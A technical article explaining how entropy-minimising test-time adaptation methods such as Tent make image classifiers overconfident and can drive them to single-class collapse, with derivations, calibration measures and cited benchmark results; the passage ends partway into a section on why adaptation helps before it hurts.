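# Overconfidence from entropy minimisation in test-time adaptation, and the methods that try to counter it

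## Test-time adaptation, prediction entropy and calibration

Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods update a trained machine-learning model during use, from the unlabelled inputs it receives, to recover accuracy lost when those inputs differ from its training data. The most common approach, entropy minimisation, adjusts the model so that its predictions on the new inputs become less uncertain. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. On standard tests, entropy minimisation removes a good part of their errors, at least for a while, but it raises their confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. Accuracy therefore has to be measured separately from calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

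### Distribution shift and missing labels

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and the error rate its developers measure before release holds for new inputs only if they resemble those examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. Snow, an out-of-focus lens or a worn sensor can cause it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, has an error rate of 23.9% on clean pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) reports 82.4% for a standard ResNet-50 on heavily corrupted versions of ImageNet pictures.

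There is rarely time during use to label some of the new data and retrain the model, because predictions are due before anyone can collect and annotate the inputs. The original training data may also be unavailable. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tent* that a developer may withhold them for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and that processing them again may take too much computation. They use the term fully test-time adaptation for adapting with only the trained model and a stream of unlabelled inputs. Test-time training, an earlier approach, also updates the model during use, but it first adds a side task to the original training, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that this rules it out for anyone who has only the finished model. The model before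 any adaptation is called the source model.

### From logits to entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_C for C classes, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that largest probability is the confidence. Prediction entropy takes in the whole set of probabilities:

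H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

It is zero when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log C, when all classes are equally probable.

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, gives a picture logits of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so it predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.665. The entropy is 0.83 (using natural logarithms), against a maximum of log 3, about 1.10. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 and lowers the entropy to 0.44, but the prediction is still "cat". Entropy can serve as a training signal without labels because calculating it doesn't require the true class. For the same reason, a fall in entropy doesn't prove that the classifier has improved.

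### How Tent works

Tent, short for "test entropy", is the method from which most of this literature descends. It acts on the normalisation layers that sit between the other layers of a deep network. For each feature channel, such a layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ,  x′ = γx̄ + β

In an ordinary classifier μ, σ, γ and β all stay fixed after training. Tent changes them in a loop:

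1. Before the first batch, Tent discards the means and standard deviations from the training data. It freezes every parameter except the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the model.
2. A batch of inputs arrives, 64 pictures at a time in the ImageNet experiments. In the forward pass each normalisation layer computes μ and σ afresh from this batch.
3. The softmax outputs are the predictions for the batch. Tent computes the entropy of each one, and the mean over the batch is the loss.
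4. A backward pass computes how the loss changes with each scale and shift, and the optimiser takes one step that lowers it.
5. The next batch goes through the updated model. Since the update follows the prediction, a batch profits from the steps taken on earlier batches and not from its own.

Besides being faster, using a whole batch makes it harder for Tent to reduce entropy trivially. If Tent minimised the entropy of a single prediction, the easiest solution would be to give all probability to the class that was already most likely. Sharing parameters across many images makes this harder, but a model that predicts the same class for every input with full confidence also has zero entropy. This is the extreme case of collapse, in which adaptation leaves a model worse than its source model.

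Experiments also support restricting updates to scales and shifts. When Wang and colleagues let Tent update all parameters, it never improved on the source model. Updating only the last layer helped at first but then hurt performance.

Tent recomputes μ and σ from the test batch and also takes gradient steps to minimise entropy. The first step can be used alone, as a method called test-time normalisation. On CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted pictures in 100 classes, the source model's error at the highest severity was 67.2%. Test-time normalisation reduced it to 42.6%, and Tent to 37.3%, so more than four fifths of the improvement came from a step that does not involve entropy. On the larger ImageNet-C benchmark, the error was 49.9% for test-time normalisation and 44.0% for Tent, while the best method that makes the model more robust by training with added noise alone had an error of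 50.2%. Tent brought no improvement on newly collected test sets that follow the original collection procedure, and it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a digit classifier was moved from handwriting to photographed house numbers.

Later methods keep the adaptation loop but change parts of it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists methods that restrict which inputs contribute to the update, and several that replace entropy with another loss.

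### Why lower entropy should mean fewer errors

Entropy minimisation is older than TTA and comes from semi-supervised learning, where a few examples have labels and many do not. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) starts from the fact that unlabelled inputs carry no information about the labels without some assumption about how inputs relate to classes. It assumes that classes are well separated, in which case few inputs should lie near the boundary between two classes. Inputs near a boundary receive uncertain predictions, so a penalty on entropy favours boundaries that run through sparse regions of the data.

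Grandvalet and Bengio added this penalty to the ordinary training objective, so that the model maximised its fit to the labelled examples minus λ times the entropy on the unlabelled ones. They chose the weight λ by cross-validation (repeated checks on labelled examples held out of training). In tests on artificial data with two classes, the average error was 14.1%, against 14.9% for the same kind of model trained without the unlabelled examples. The unlabelled examples helped most where the classes overlapped little. They also tested data that deliberately violated the assumption, with a true boundary that cut each cluster in half. There, cross-validation gave a λ close to zero, and the model did about as well as one trained on the labelled examples alone.

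Tent has no such safeguard. Entropy is its only loss, and it has no labels for tuning a weight, so the justification has to come from the source model. On CIFAR-100-C, Wang, Shelhamer and their co-authors found that predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and that heavier corruption went with higher entropy. They concluded that certainty could stand in for supervision. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that confident predictions on the new data must usually be correct for this to work.

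The correlation is real, but it explains less than one might expect. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) took images with added noise and removed the 45% that the source model classified correctly. They ran Tent on the rest and measured accuracy on held-out images. Accuracy rose by 10.50%, against 12.38% when Tent adapted on all the images. Even after they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.88%. Tent's early steps therefore don't work mainly by strengthening answers that were already right, which makes it harder to argue that the added confidence goes to correct predictions.

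### Calibration and its measurement

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). A classifier is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions by confidence into M bins of equal width, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in the bin:

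ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose 100 predictions are split into two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for confidence above 0.5. The lower bin holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.4, and 20 of them are right, so its accuracy is 0.5 and the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.1. The upper bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.8, and 39 of them are right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and its gap is 0.15. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions, which gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13.

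Overall this model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.64 and an accuracy of 0.59. If 12 predictions in the lower bin were right instead of 20, and 57 in the upper bin instead of 39, each gap would keep its size but change sign. Accuracy would rise to 0.69 and the model would be underconfident, but the ECE would still be 0.13. ECE uses the absolute values of the gaps, so it cannot show the direction of the error. To tell whether a method causes overconfidence, one has to compare average confidence with accuracy as well.

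A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) notes that a model can be perfectly calibrated by returning the overall class frequencies for every input, so that its prediction is the same whatever the input is. Calibration can also change while accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, chosen on held-out data, which changes every confidence but not which class comes first, so accuracy is unaffected (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021). Doubling the logits in the cat example was temperature scaling with a temperature of one half.

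TTA starts from predictions whose confidence is already unreliable, because many source models are overconfident and distribution shift worsens their calibration. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on small images in 100 classes. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues tested 80 combinations of distortion and intensity and found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorated as the shift grew. Temperature scaling tuned on clean data kept the ECE low under mild shift but lost its effect under strong shift.

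Overconfidence matters when someone acts on a model's confidence. Guo and colleagues describe a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure about an obstacle, and a diagnostic system that should pass a patient to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both safeguards depend on confidence falling when the model is likely to be wrong. Suppose the diagnostic system refers every case with confidence below 0.8. A case with the same probabilities as the cat example has a confidence of 0.665, so it goes to the doctor. If adaptation doubles the logits, the confidence rises to 0.867 and the case is no longer referred, though there is no new evidence about the patient. The error rate doesn't change, because the predicted class is the same.

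### ImageNet-C and the three settings

Researchers usually test these methods on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and a digital group that includes contrast changes, pixelation and JPEG compression. Most imitate problems that occur with real cameras. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the benchmark measures how well a model handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are smaller datasets made in the same way.

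Error rates from different papers are not always directly comparable. Tent's 44.0% is an average over all five severities, while much of the later work reports only the highest severity, where errors are much higher.

How often the model resets to its source weights matters at least as much as the severity. In the episodic setting it resets after every sample or batch, so a bad update can't affect later inputs, but Niu, Wu and colleagues point out that the model also can't build on what it learned from earlier ones. In the single-domain setting the model adapts through all the batches of one corruption and resets before the next, which requires knowing when the corruption changes. The continual setting, also called lifelong, has no resets. Wang, Fink and their co-authors proposed it because a car can drive from sun into rain, or out of a tunnel, without any signal that its inputs have changed.

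On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Tent's average error was 18.6% when the model was reset before each corruption and 20.7% when it was not. Test-time normalisation had an error of 20.4%, so without resets the entropy steps slightly increased the error over the full sequence. On CIFAR-100-C without resets, Tent's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the fifteenth and last. The last corruption was no harder than the first, since test-time normalisation had errors of 41.2% and 42.1% on them respectively. The unadapted source model also had an error of 41.2% on the last corruption.

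## Why minimising entropy raises confidence without checking correctness

Tent's errors on CIFAR-100-C built up through many small updates, each of which favoured the classes that were already most probable. This follows from the gradient of the entropy, which does not depend on the true class.

### The gradient for one class

An optimiser lowers a loss by moving each number it controls a small way against the gradient. Take the logits of a single prediction, and suppose for now that the optimiser can move them directly. Changing logit k changes every probability, because every probability has exp(z_k) in its denominator:

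∂pᵢ/∂z_k = pᵢ(1[i = k] − p_k)

Here 1[i = k] stands for 1 if i is k, and for 0 otherwise. The entropy H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ changes by −(log pᵢ + 1) per unit of change in pᵢ. The chain rule multiplies the two and adds up over the classes:

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(log p_k + 1) + p_k Σᵢ pᵢ(log pᵢ + 1)

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, since the probabilities add up to one and Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ is −H. The ones then cancel:

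∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(log p_k + H)

A descent step on the entropy H changes each logit in proportion to p_k(log p_k + H), where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. It therefore raises the logit of every class with a probability above e^(−H) and lowers the logit of every class below that cut-off. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the same derivation in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* and note that the gradient acts on all classes at once, so it sharpens the whole distribution.

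Suppose a classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for fox. The entropy is about 1.03 nats, and minimising it raises the logits only of classes with a probability above about 0.357, which here is just cat. One step of size 1 changes the logits by +0.168 for cat, −0.052 for dog and −0.116 for fox, and the probabilities become 0.561, 0.270 and 0.169.

The most probable class is always above the cut-off e^(−H) unless all classes are equally probable, because e^(−H) is a weighted geometric average of the probabilities and the largest can't be below their average. It also gets the largest push, so its probability rises. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) proves that entropy descent can raise the largest probability, assuming all the others fall when it rises. That assumption is a simplification, because with probabilities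 of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 the cut-off is about 0.38, and the first two both rise while the third falls. The gap between the first two still widens, because the push grows with p_k above the cut-off.

### What a label would change

If the picture shows a dog, the step is the same as if it showed a cat, because the gradient depends only on the three probabilities. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class y. Descent on that loss moves logit k in proportion to 1[k = y] − p_k, so with the label "dog" the pushes would be −0.5 for cat, +0.7 for dog and −0.2 for fox. Entropy descent instead raises the cat logit and lowers the dog logit.

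Minimising entropy often makes the model lose a correct answer it could have recovered. Huang and colleagues examined images with heavy frost corruption that had been misclassified by CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written class names. In a substantial share of these images, the true class scored only slightly below the class CLIP chose. Minimising the entropy of such a prediction widens that gap.

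*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) includes a lemma showing that the entropy of a two-class prediction depends on the size of the logit but not on its sign, which determines the predicted class. Two models that are equally confident but predict opposite classes on some inputs therefore have the same loss, and the objective does not favour the one that is right.

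Tent changes the logits indirectly, by updating the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. It backpropagates each picture's gradient to these parameters, and the optimiser takes one step on the batch average. All inputs share these parameters, so a picture's prediction after the step also depends on the other pictures in the batch. Answers can therefore change, and accuracy can rise even when the model adapts only on pictures it gets wrong, as Press and colleagues found. The formula describes each picture's contribution to the update, which always favours the class the model already ranks highest.

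### Lower entropy with the same answers

Doubling the logits in the cat example lowered the entropy and left the answer alone. The same holds for any factor a greater than 1, and the entropy then changes at the rate

dH/da = −a · Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the original logits, weighted by the probabilities at the current a. A variance is never negative, so the entropy goes down for every prediction except those with nothing left to sharpen: an even split, where all logits are equal, and a prediction that is already certain, where one class holds all the weight.

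If a model in a two-class task gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero. Tripling the logits raises every confidence to about 0.93, including for the 30% of answers that are wrong. Accuracy stays at 70%, so the ECE rises to about 23 points.

Entropy meanwhile drops from 0.61 to 0.26, which looks like a large improvement, but the model has become worse by cross-entropy, which needs the labels and rises from 0.61 to 0.84. The two losses were equal at the start because entropy is the average cross-entropy a model would have if the true classes occurred with the probabilities it predicts, as they do for a calibrated two-class model. Once confidence exceeds accuracy, entropy no longer estimates the real error.

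Whether tripling the logits worsens a model's calibration depends on its initial accuracy and confidence. If the model had been right 93% of the time at a confidence of 0.70, tripling the logits would have removed nearly all of its calibration error. Entropy descent scales up the logits in the same way whether or not the model's accuracy justifies the higher confidence.

Tent freezes the last layer, so it can't multiply the logits directly. It can raise the scales γ in the normalisation layers, which enlarges the features that feed the last layer, and larger features tend to produce larger logits. *ZeroSiam* (2025) lists this inflation of the logits' overall size as one of the shortcuts open to entropy minimisation, along with the drift of all predictions towards one dominant class. In the Tent paper, Wang and colleagues noted that adaptation on a substitute task usually needs some limit,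 because too much progress on it can interfere with the real task, but they argued that their entropy objective did not need one. The scaling argument is a good reason to doubt that. In practice, predictions also become more confident without the answer changing, for example in the vision-language models that *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) examines.

### Why the push fades near certainty

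With two classes, the push on the leading logit simplifies to p(1 − p) · log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the confidence. It rises from zero at p = 0.5 to 0.178 at 0.7 and peaks at about 0.224 near 0.82, then falls to 0.198 at 0.9, 0.045 at 0.99 and 0.007 at 0.999. Predictions in the middle range therefore account for most of the update, and those close to certainty contribute very little.

Ma, Li and Xiang, in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025), explain the fading by splitting the entropy into two terms:

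H = −Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Descent on the first term raises the logits of the most probable classes. Descent on the second lowers every logit in proportion to its probability, so the top class's logit falls most. As the top class's probability approaches 1, the first term raises its logit at a rate close to 1 and the second lowers it at the same rate, so the two cancel. They also cancel when all classes are equally probable. Ma and colleagues call the vanishing push at high confidence "reward collapse" and regard it as a defect, because the predictions that should be the most reliable then contribute almost nothing to adaptation. *Domain Alignment Meets Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) makes the same criticism and adopts a loss whose push on the top class doesn't weaken with confidence.

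The fading of the entropy gradient is the only thing in the objective that limits confidence, and it does so poorly. It takes hold only when confidence is already very high, and the gradient never reverses to bring inflated confidence back down. Because the parameters are shared, less certain images also keep enlarging the scales for all images. A labelled loss, by contrast, corrects errors. If a two-class model gives a wrong answer with confidence 0.99, descent on the cross-entropy raises the true class's logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, whereas entropy descent raises the wrong class's logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.045.

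Keeping only the first term can also reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues tested this in Tent, resetting the model before each new shift. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 41.7% with a ResNet-50, but fell from 53.1% to 48.6% with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

### When a doubtful answer is the right one

Entropy minimisation can reinforce a wrong class, but it can also worsen a prediction that is already as good as possible. Suppose noise has destroyed so much of a picture that, among 100 pictures that look like it, 50 show cats, 30 dogs and 20 foxes. The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are then exactly right. Their entropy of 1.03 is data uncertainty, which comes from the input and would remain even with better weights. Model uncertainty is the doubt that better weights could remove, for instance when a model has seen too few foggy pictures.

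A single set of softmax probabilities doesn't separate the two, and the entropy loss penalises both alike. If gradient descent pushes the confidence on these 100 pictures up to 0.95, the model is still right on 50 of them at best, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least 45 points. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise Tent and its descendants because severely corrupted inputs should get fairly low confidence, but the entropy loss drives every prediction towards certainty.

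The objection is strongest under heavy corruption, where TTA is most needed, because the classes then overlap and Grandvalet and Bengio's case for the entropy penalty depends on well-separated classes.

### Measuring the effect

*Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that the confidence of SHOT, an earlier method, exceeded its accuracy, and attributed this to optimising entropy "regardless of true labels". SHOT combines entropy minimisation with pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions reused as if they were true labels. The paper's own method, AdaContrast, also uses pseudo-labels, but it averages them over similar images and trains the network to give two altered versions of one picture similar features. On VisDA-C, a benchmark with 12 object classes, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.97% for SHOT and 0.65% for AdaContrast. The maximum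 calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst confidence bin, was 39.16% for SHOT and 8.20% for AdaContrast.

The comparison is weak evidence about entropy because the two methods differ in several components. AdaContrast was also more accurate, at 86.8% against 83.0% averaged over classes, and higher accuracy by itself narrows an overconfidence gap. The maximum calibration error also does not account for how few predictions the worst bin may hold.

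In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Calibration error roughly tripled between the start and end of the stream because the model became more overconfident, and the error rose steadily when measured over a sliding window. The type of corruption never changed, so a change in the inputs can't explain the rise. A steady rise is what one would expect if sharpening accumulated with each update.

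They also ran the reverse experiment, with a frozen model and a stream that passed through all 15 corruptions. The ECE was about 20% for both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the relation between confidence and accuracy differed markedly between the two groups, and the error fluctuated a lot in between. So calibration under TTA depends on both the data and the model, and a temperature fitted before release can't adjust to changes in either. Combined with Tent on a ResNet-50, such a temperature left an ECE of 22.7% on CIFAR-10-C when the model was given one corruption at a time. On CIFAR-100-C the ECE was 9.6% in that setting and 51.7% when the corruptions came in stretches of varying length. Nam and colleagues' own correction, SICL, instead derives confidence from how well the model's predictions agree across restyled versions of an input.

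### Better calibrated than the source model, and still overconfident

None of this means that a model adapted with Tent has to be worse calibrated than the source model. Often it is much better. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, measured a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-C before adaptation, with Tent, and with Tent's entropy loss doubled:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
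| Source model | 18.4% | 37.4% | 19.0% |
| Tent | 34.2% | 40.5% | 6.4% |
| Tent, doubled loss | 36.6% | 43.9% | 7.3% |

Tent cut the ECE by two thirds, to 6.4%. Average confidence rose by about 3 points, but accuracy rose by almost 16, which closed most of the gap between them. The model is still overconfident, and the remaining 6.3-point gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE.

The second and third rows isolate the effect of the entropy loss because they differ only in its strength, whereas part of Tent's gain over the first row comes from the recomputed normalisation statistics. Doubling the loss raised accuracy by 2.4 points and confidence by 3.4 points. It also raised the ECE, so selecting by accuracy alone would favour the doubled loss despite its worse calibration.

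This may also explain why the table differs from the tripling that Nam and colleagues saw. They compared two points in one run, while Kim and colleagues compared a whole run with an unadapted model. Fresh normalisation statistics can improve calibration considerably in the first batch, before the entropy steps undo some of that improvement. The two experiments used different data and networks, so this is only a plausible explanation.

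Whether Tent is overconfident or underconfident also depends on the source model. On foggy ImageNet-C pictures, its confidence stayed above its accuracy throughout the stream with ResNet-34 and below it with the smaller EfficientNet-B0. The gap did not close in either case as adaptation went on. An underconfident model can gain some confidence before it becomes overconfident, but nothing in the objective stops the increase at that point.

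### The over-certainty phenomenon and a remedy

Amin and Kim (2024) named this effect in *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern UDA Algorithms* (UDA is unsupervised domain adaptation, the wider family that includes TTA). They measured accuracy, ECE and entropy on several benchmarks. Home Office has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs. PACS also has four styles, including sketches and cartoons, and Digits combines three collections of numerals. In the table, certainty distillation is their method, and entropy is in bits.

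| Data and network | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office, EfficientNet | Source model | 66.5% | 19.8% | 0.64 |
| | Tent | 68.4% | 21.1% | 0.46 |
| | Certainty distillation | 67.2% | 6.2% | 1.56 |
| Digits, small network | Source model | 58.9% | 30.1% | 0.44 |
| | Tent | 64.5% | 26.2% | 0.40 |
| | Certainty distillation | 64.8% | 16.9% | 1.22 |
| PACS, MobileNet | Source model | 84.1% | 11.1% | 0.18 |
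| | Tent | 84.8% | 10.8% | 0.16 |
| | Certainty distillation | 84.8% | 7.5% | 0.37 |

Tent lowered the entropy every time, but raised the ECE only on Home Office. It lowered the ECE on Digits and PACS, and Amin and Kim acknowledge such cases. They claim only that calibration stays worse than it needs to be, which the last row of each group supports. T3A was the most accurate method on Home Office, at 68.6%, but also had the highest ECE, 26.7%. It keeps a store of low-entropy examples for each class and classifies by similarity to them. T3A has no entropy loss, yet the entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.19, so overconfidence can arise without gradient descent on the entropy. Relying on the model's own confident predictions is apparently enough.

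Amin and Kim attribute the overconfidence to losses that reduce entropy without regard to how certain the model was on its training data, and to methods that treat low entropy as a sign of a reliable prediction. They use a two-class example to show why low entropy can mislead. A training image with scores of 8.0 and 7.29 has an entropy of 0.92 bits. A new image with scores of 0.92 and almost zero has an entropy of 0.86 bits, so it looks more reliable even though it barely resembles either class. This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between scores and ignores how large they are.

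Certainty distillation uses this lost information to decide how far to soften each prediction. It keeps two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, and two numbers from training: the average entropy H₀ and the median length κ of the logit vector. For each batch it does the following:

1. The teacher computes logits z for each input, with entropy H.
2. The method sets a starting temperature t = T_min + (sigmoid(H − H₀) / H_max)(T_max − T_min). The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, H_max is the largest possible entropy, and T_min and T_max are normally 1.2 and 5. Higher entropy gives a higher temperature.
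3. It multiplies t by 1 + 0.4(1.5 − 1.5 · sigmoid(‖z‖ / κ)), where ‖z‖ is the length of the logit vector. The factor is larger for short vectors, so the weakly matching picture in the counterexample gets the strongest softening.
4. The student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's softened probabilities.
5. The method divides the student's logits by the batch's average temperature.

The student learns from targets that are less certain than the teacher's raw output, so training no longer keeps pushing it towards certainty. In an ablation, computing a temperature for each input gave a lower ECE than using a single temperature tuned on the training data. However, the method needs H₀ and κ from whoever trained the model, so it still depends somewhat on the source data.

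The method's effect on accuracy is modest. The preprint claimed the best accuracy on most of the shifts it tested. *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Amin and Kim, 2025), the version published a year later, claims the best calibration but only matches other methods on accuracy.

The formula also assumes that the model is overconfident. Both factors are greater than 1, so the temperature always softens the predictions, even for a model that is already calibrated or too cautious. In a mild example from the Home Office results, the EfficientNet source model had an ECE of 0.24% on the Real World pictures, and Tent left it at 0.25%. Certainty distillation raised it to 0.72%, which is still low but three times the source model's ECE.

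## How repeated entropy updates lead to collapse

Entropy minimisation can make a model more overconfident without changing its predicted labels, in which case a suitable temperature would correct most of the overconfidence. But repeated updates also change the labels, and rescaling the logits can't restore the original ones, so a method that lowers the error rate at first can end up far worse than the source model.

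### Three kinds of damage

Inflated confidence is the harm described so far, in which the logits grow while the top class stays the same.

Error accumulation means that updates reinforce wrong predictions and spread them to other inputs. When a model classifies a fox as a dog, the update shifts the normalisation layers, which process every later image, towards "dog". The model then misclassifies some foxes it would have recognised, and these errors feed into the next update. Accuracy falls, though the predictions may still cover many classes.

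The end state is single-class collapse, in which the model gives every input the same answer. Counting how many inputs the model assigns to each class usually reveals the collapse without labels.

The three can occur together. *ZeroSiam* tracked Tent on ImageNet-C snow images at the highest severity, using a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image rather than over the batch. The logit vectors grew rapidly in length, and a growing part of them was common to all inputs. The added length inflates confidence, while the growing common part leads towards a single class. Press and colleagues had argued that growing logits are not a problem in most test-time adaptation because the last layer stays frozen, but freezing it did not prevent the growth, at least on this network.

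Geometric evidence also suggests why wrong predictions are hard to correct. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) compared each image's features (the input to the last layer) with the last layer's weights for each class. ("Neural collapse" here means a regular pattern that features form late in training, not the failure this section describes.) For misclassified ImageNet-C images, the features lay much closer to the weights of the wrong class than to those of the true class, and the gap widened as the corruption became more severe.

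### A classifier with one shared bias

Collapse can occur even in a very small model, such as a classifier with two classes, A and B, and one logit z per input. The probability of A is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the classifier predicts A when z is positive and B when z is negative. Before adaptation, 60% of the inputs have a logit of +1, 40% have a logit of −1, and every prediction is correct. Adaptation can change only a bias b, which is added to every logit and is a crude stand-in for the shifts in the normalisation layers.

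On a descent step, each input pushes the bias by z · σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where z is its current logit. This is the earlier two-class push, written in terms of the logit. At the start, every push has size 0.197, upwards for A inputs and downwards for B inputs, so the net push is 0.6 × 0.197 − 0.4 × 0.197 ≈ 0.039 in favour of A.

| Bias | Logits of the 60% | Logits of the 40% | Net push | Mean entropy | Average confidence | Accuracy |
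|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | 0.039 | 0.58 | 73% | 100% |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0.087 | 0.55 | 74% | 100% |
| 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | 0.152 | 0.43 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | +4 | +2 | 0.126 | 0.20 | 94% | 60% |

By the time the bias reaches 0.5, the net push has more than doubled, because the A inputs have moved to a logit where each one pushes harder and the B inputs have moved closer to the boundary, where they push less. With steps of size 1, the bias passes 1 on the fourteenth step. All the B inputs then cross the boundary, are classified as A, and push in the same direction as the majority. The push fades once every prediction is nearly certain, but it never changes sign, so more steps cannot restore predictions of class B.

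The classifier started with perfect accuracy and was somewhat underconfident. It ended with 60% accuracy and 94% confidence. The loss, mean entropy, fell throughout, so it didn't reveal the drop in accuracy. It fell even while predictions on the B inputs were becoming less certain, because the larger group's gain in certainty outweighed the B group's drop.

An exact 50–50 split produces no net push at first, but a bias of 0.01 from any source produces a push of about 0.001 in the same direction, so the bias grows. Confident predictions protect against collapse. With starting logits of +3 and −3 and the same 60–40 split, the bias settles near 0.36 and no answer changes, because inputs push less as their predictions approach certainty, while the B inputs push harder as theirs become less certain. This kind of collapse therefore needs many uncertain predictions, along with an uneven split or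 an accidental bias. Severe distribution shift tends to produce both conditions.

### Majority takeover in segmentation

Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation*. Their inputs have logits of +a and −a, with a no larger than about 0.77. If one predicted class has a majority, gradient descent with any step size moves the bias past the boundary in a finite number of steps, and then on without limit. The theorem doesn't cover the example above, where a = 1, but the net push there is positive for every bias from zero upwards, so the bias also crosses the boundary and keeps growing without limit.

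The study looked at segmentation, where the model assigns a class to every pixel. Thousands of predictions from a single image therefore share one update, and the object of interest often fills only a small part of the image. The tests used a vision-language model that separated an object from its background and was reset after each image. Results were scored with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 1.

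On photographs of skin lesions, the unadapted model scored 0.486 and Tent scored 0.427. Test-time prompt tuning, which minimises entropy by adjusting the numerical representation of the text prompt, scored 0.006, so the lesions were almost entirely missing from its masks.

Wang and colleagues tested how closely the shared bias approximates the actual change in the logits. They took one entropy step on the prompt and split the resulting change into a part common to all pixels and a remainder. Measured by squared size, the common part made up 99.2% of the change on the skin images and between 88.7% and 95.2% on three other collections. The shared bias is therefore a close approximation for prompt tuning, but the measurement doesn't cover updates to normalisation layers.

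Takeover is not inevitable. On pet photographs, prompt tuning raised the score from 0.610 to 0.700, and on the VOC collection of everyday objects, Tent raised it from 0.532 to 0.542. Takeover can also happen without an entropy loss. The paper's remedy trains on the model's most confident pixels as if their predicted classes were true labels, and gives object and background equal total weight. Without the equal weights, the score on skin images fell from 0.587 to 0.003.

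### Why adaptation helps before it hurts

The updates only do harm in the toy example, but real adaptation usually improves accuracy at first. Press and colleagues give the best account of both the initial gain and the harm. Their account begins with an experiment in which Tent kept about 85% of its accuracy gain after they removed every image that the source model had classified correctly.

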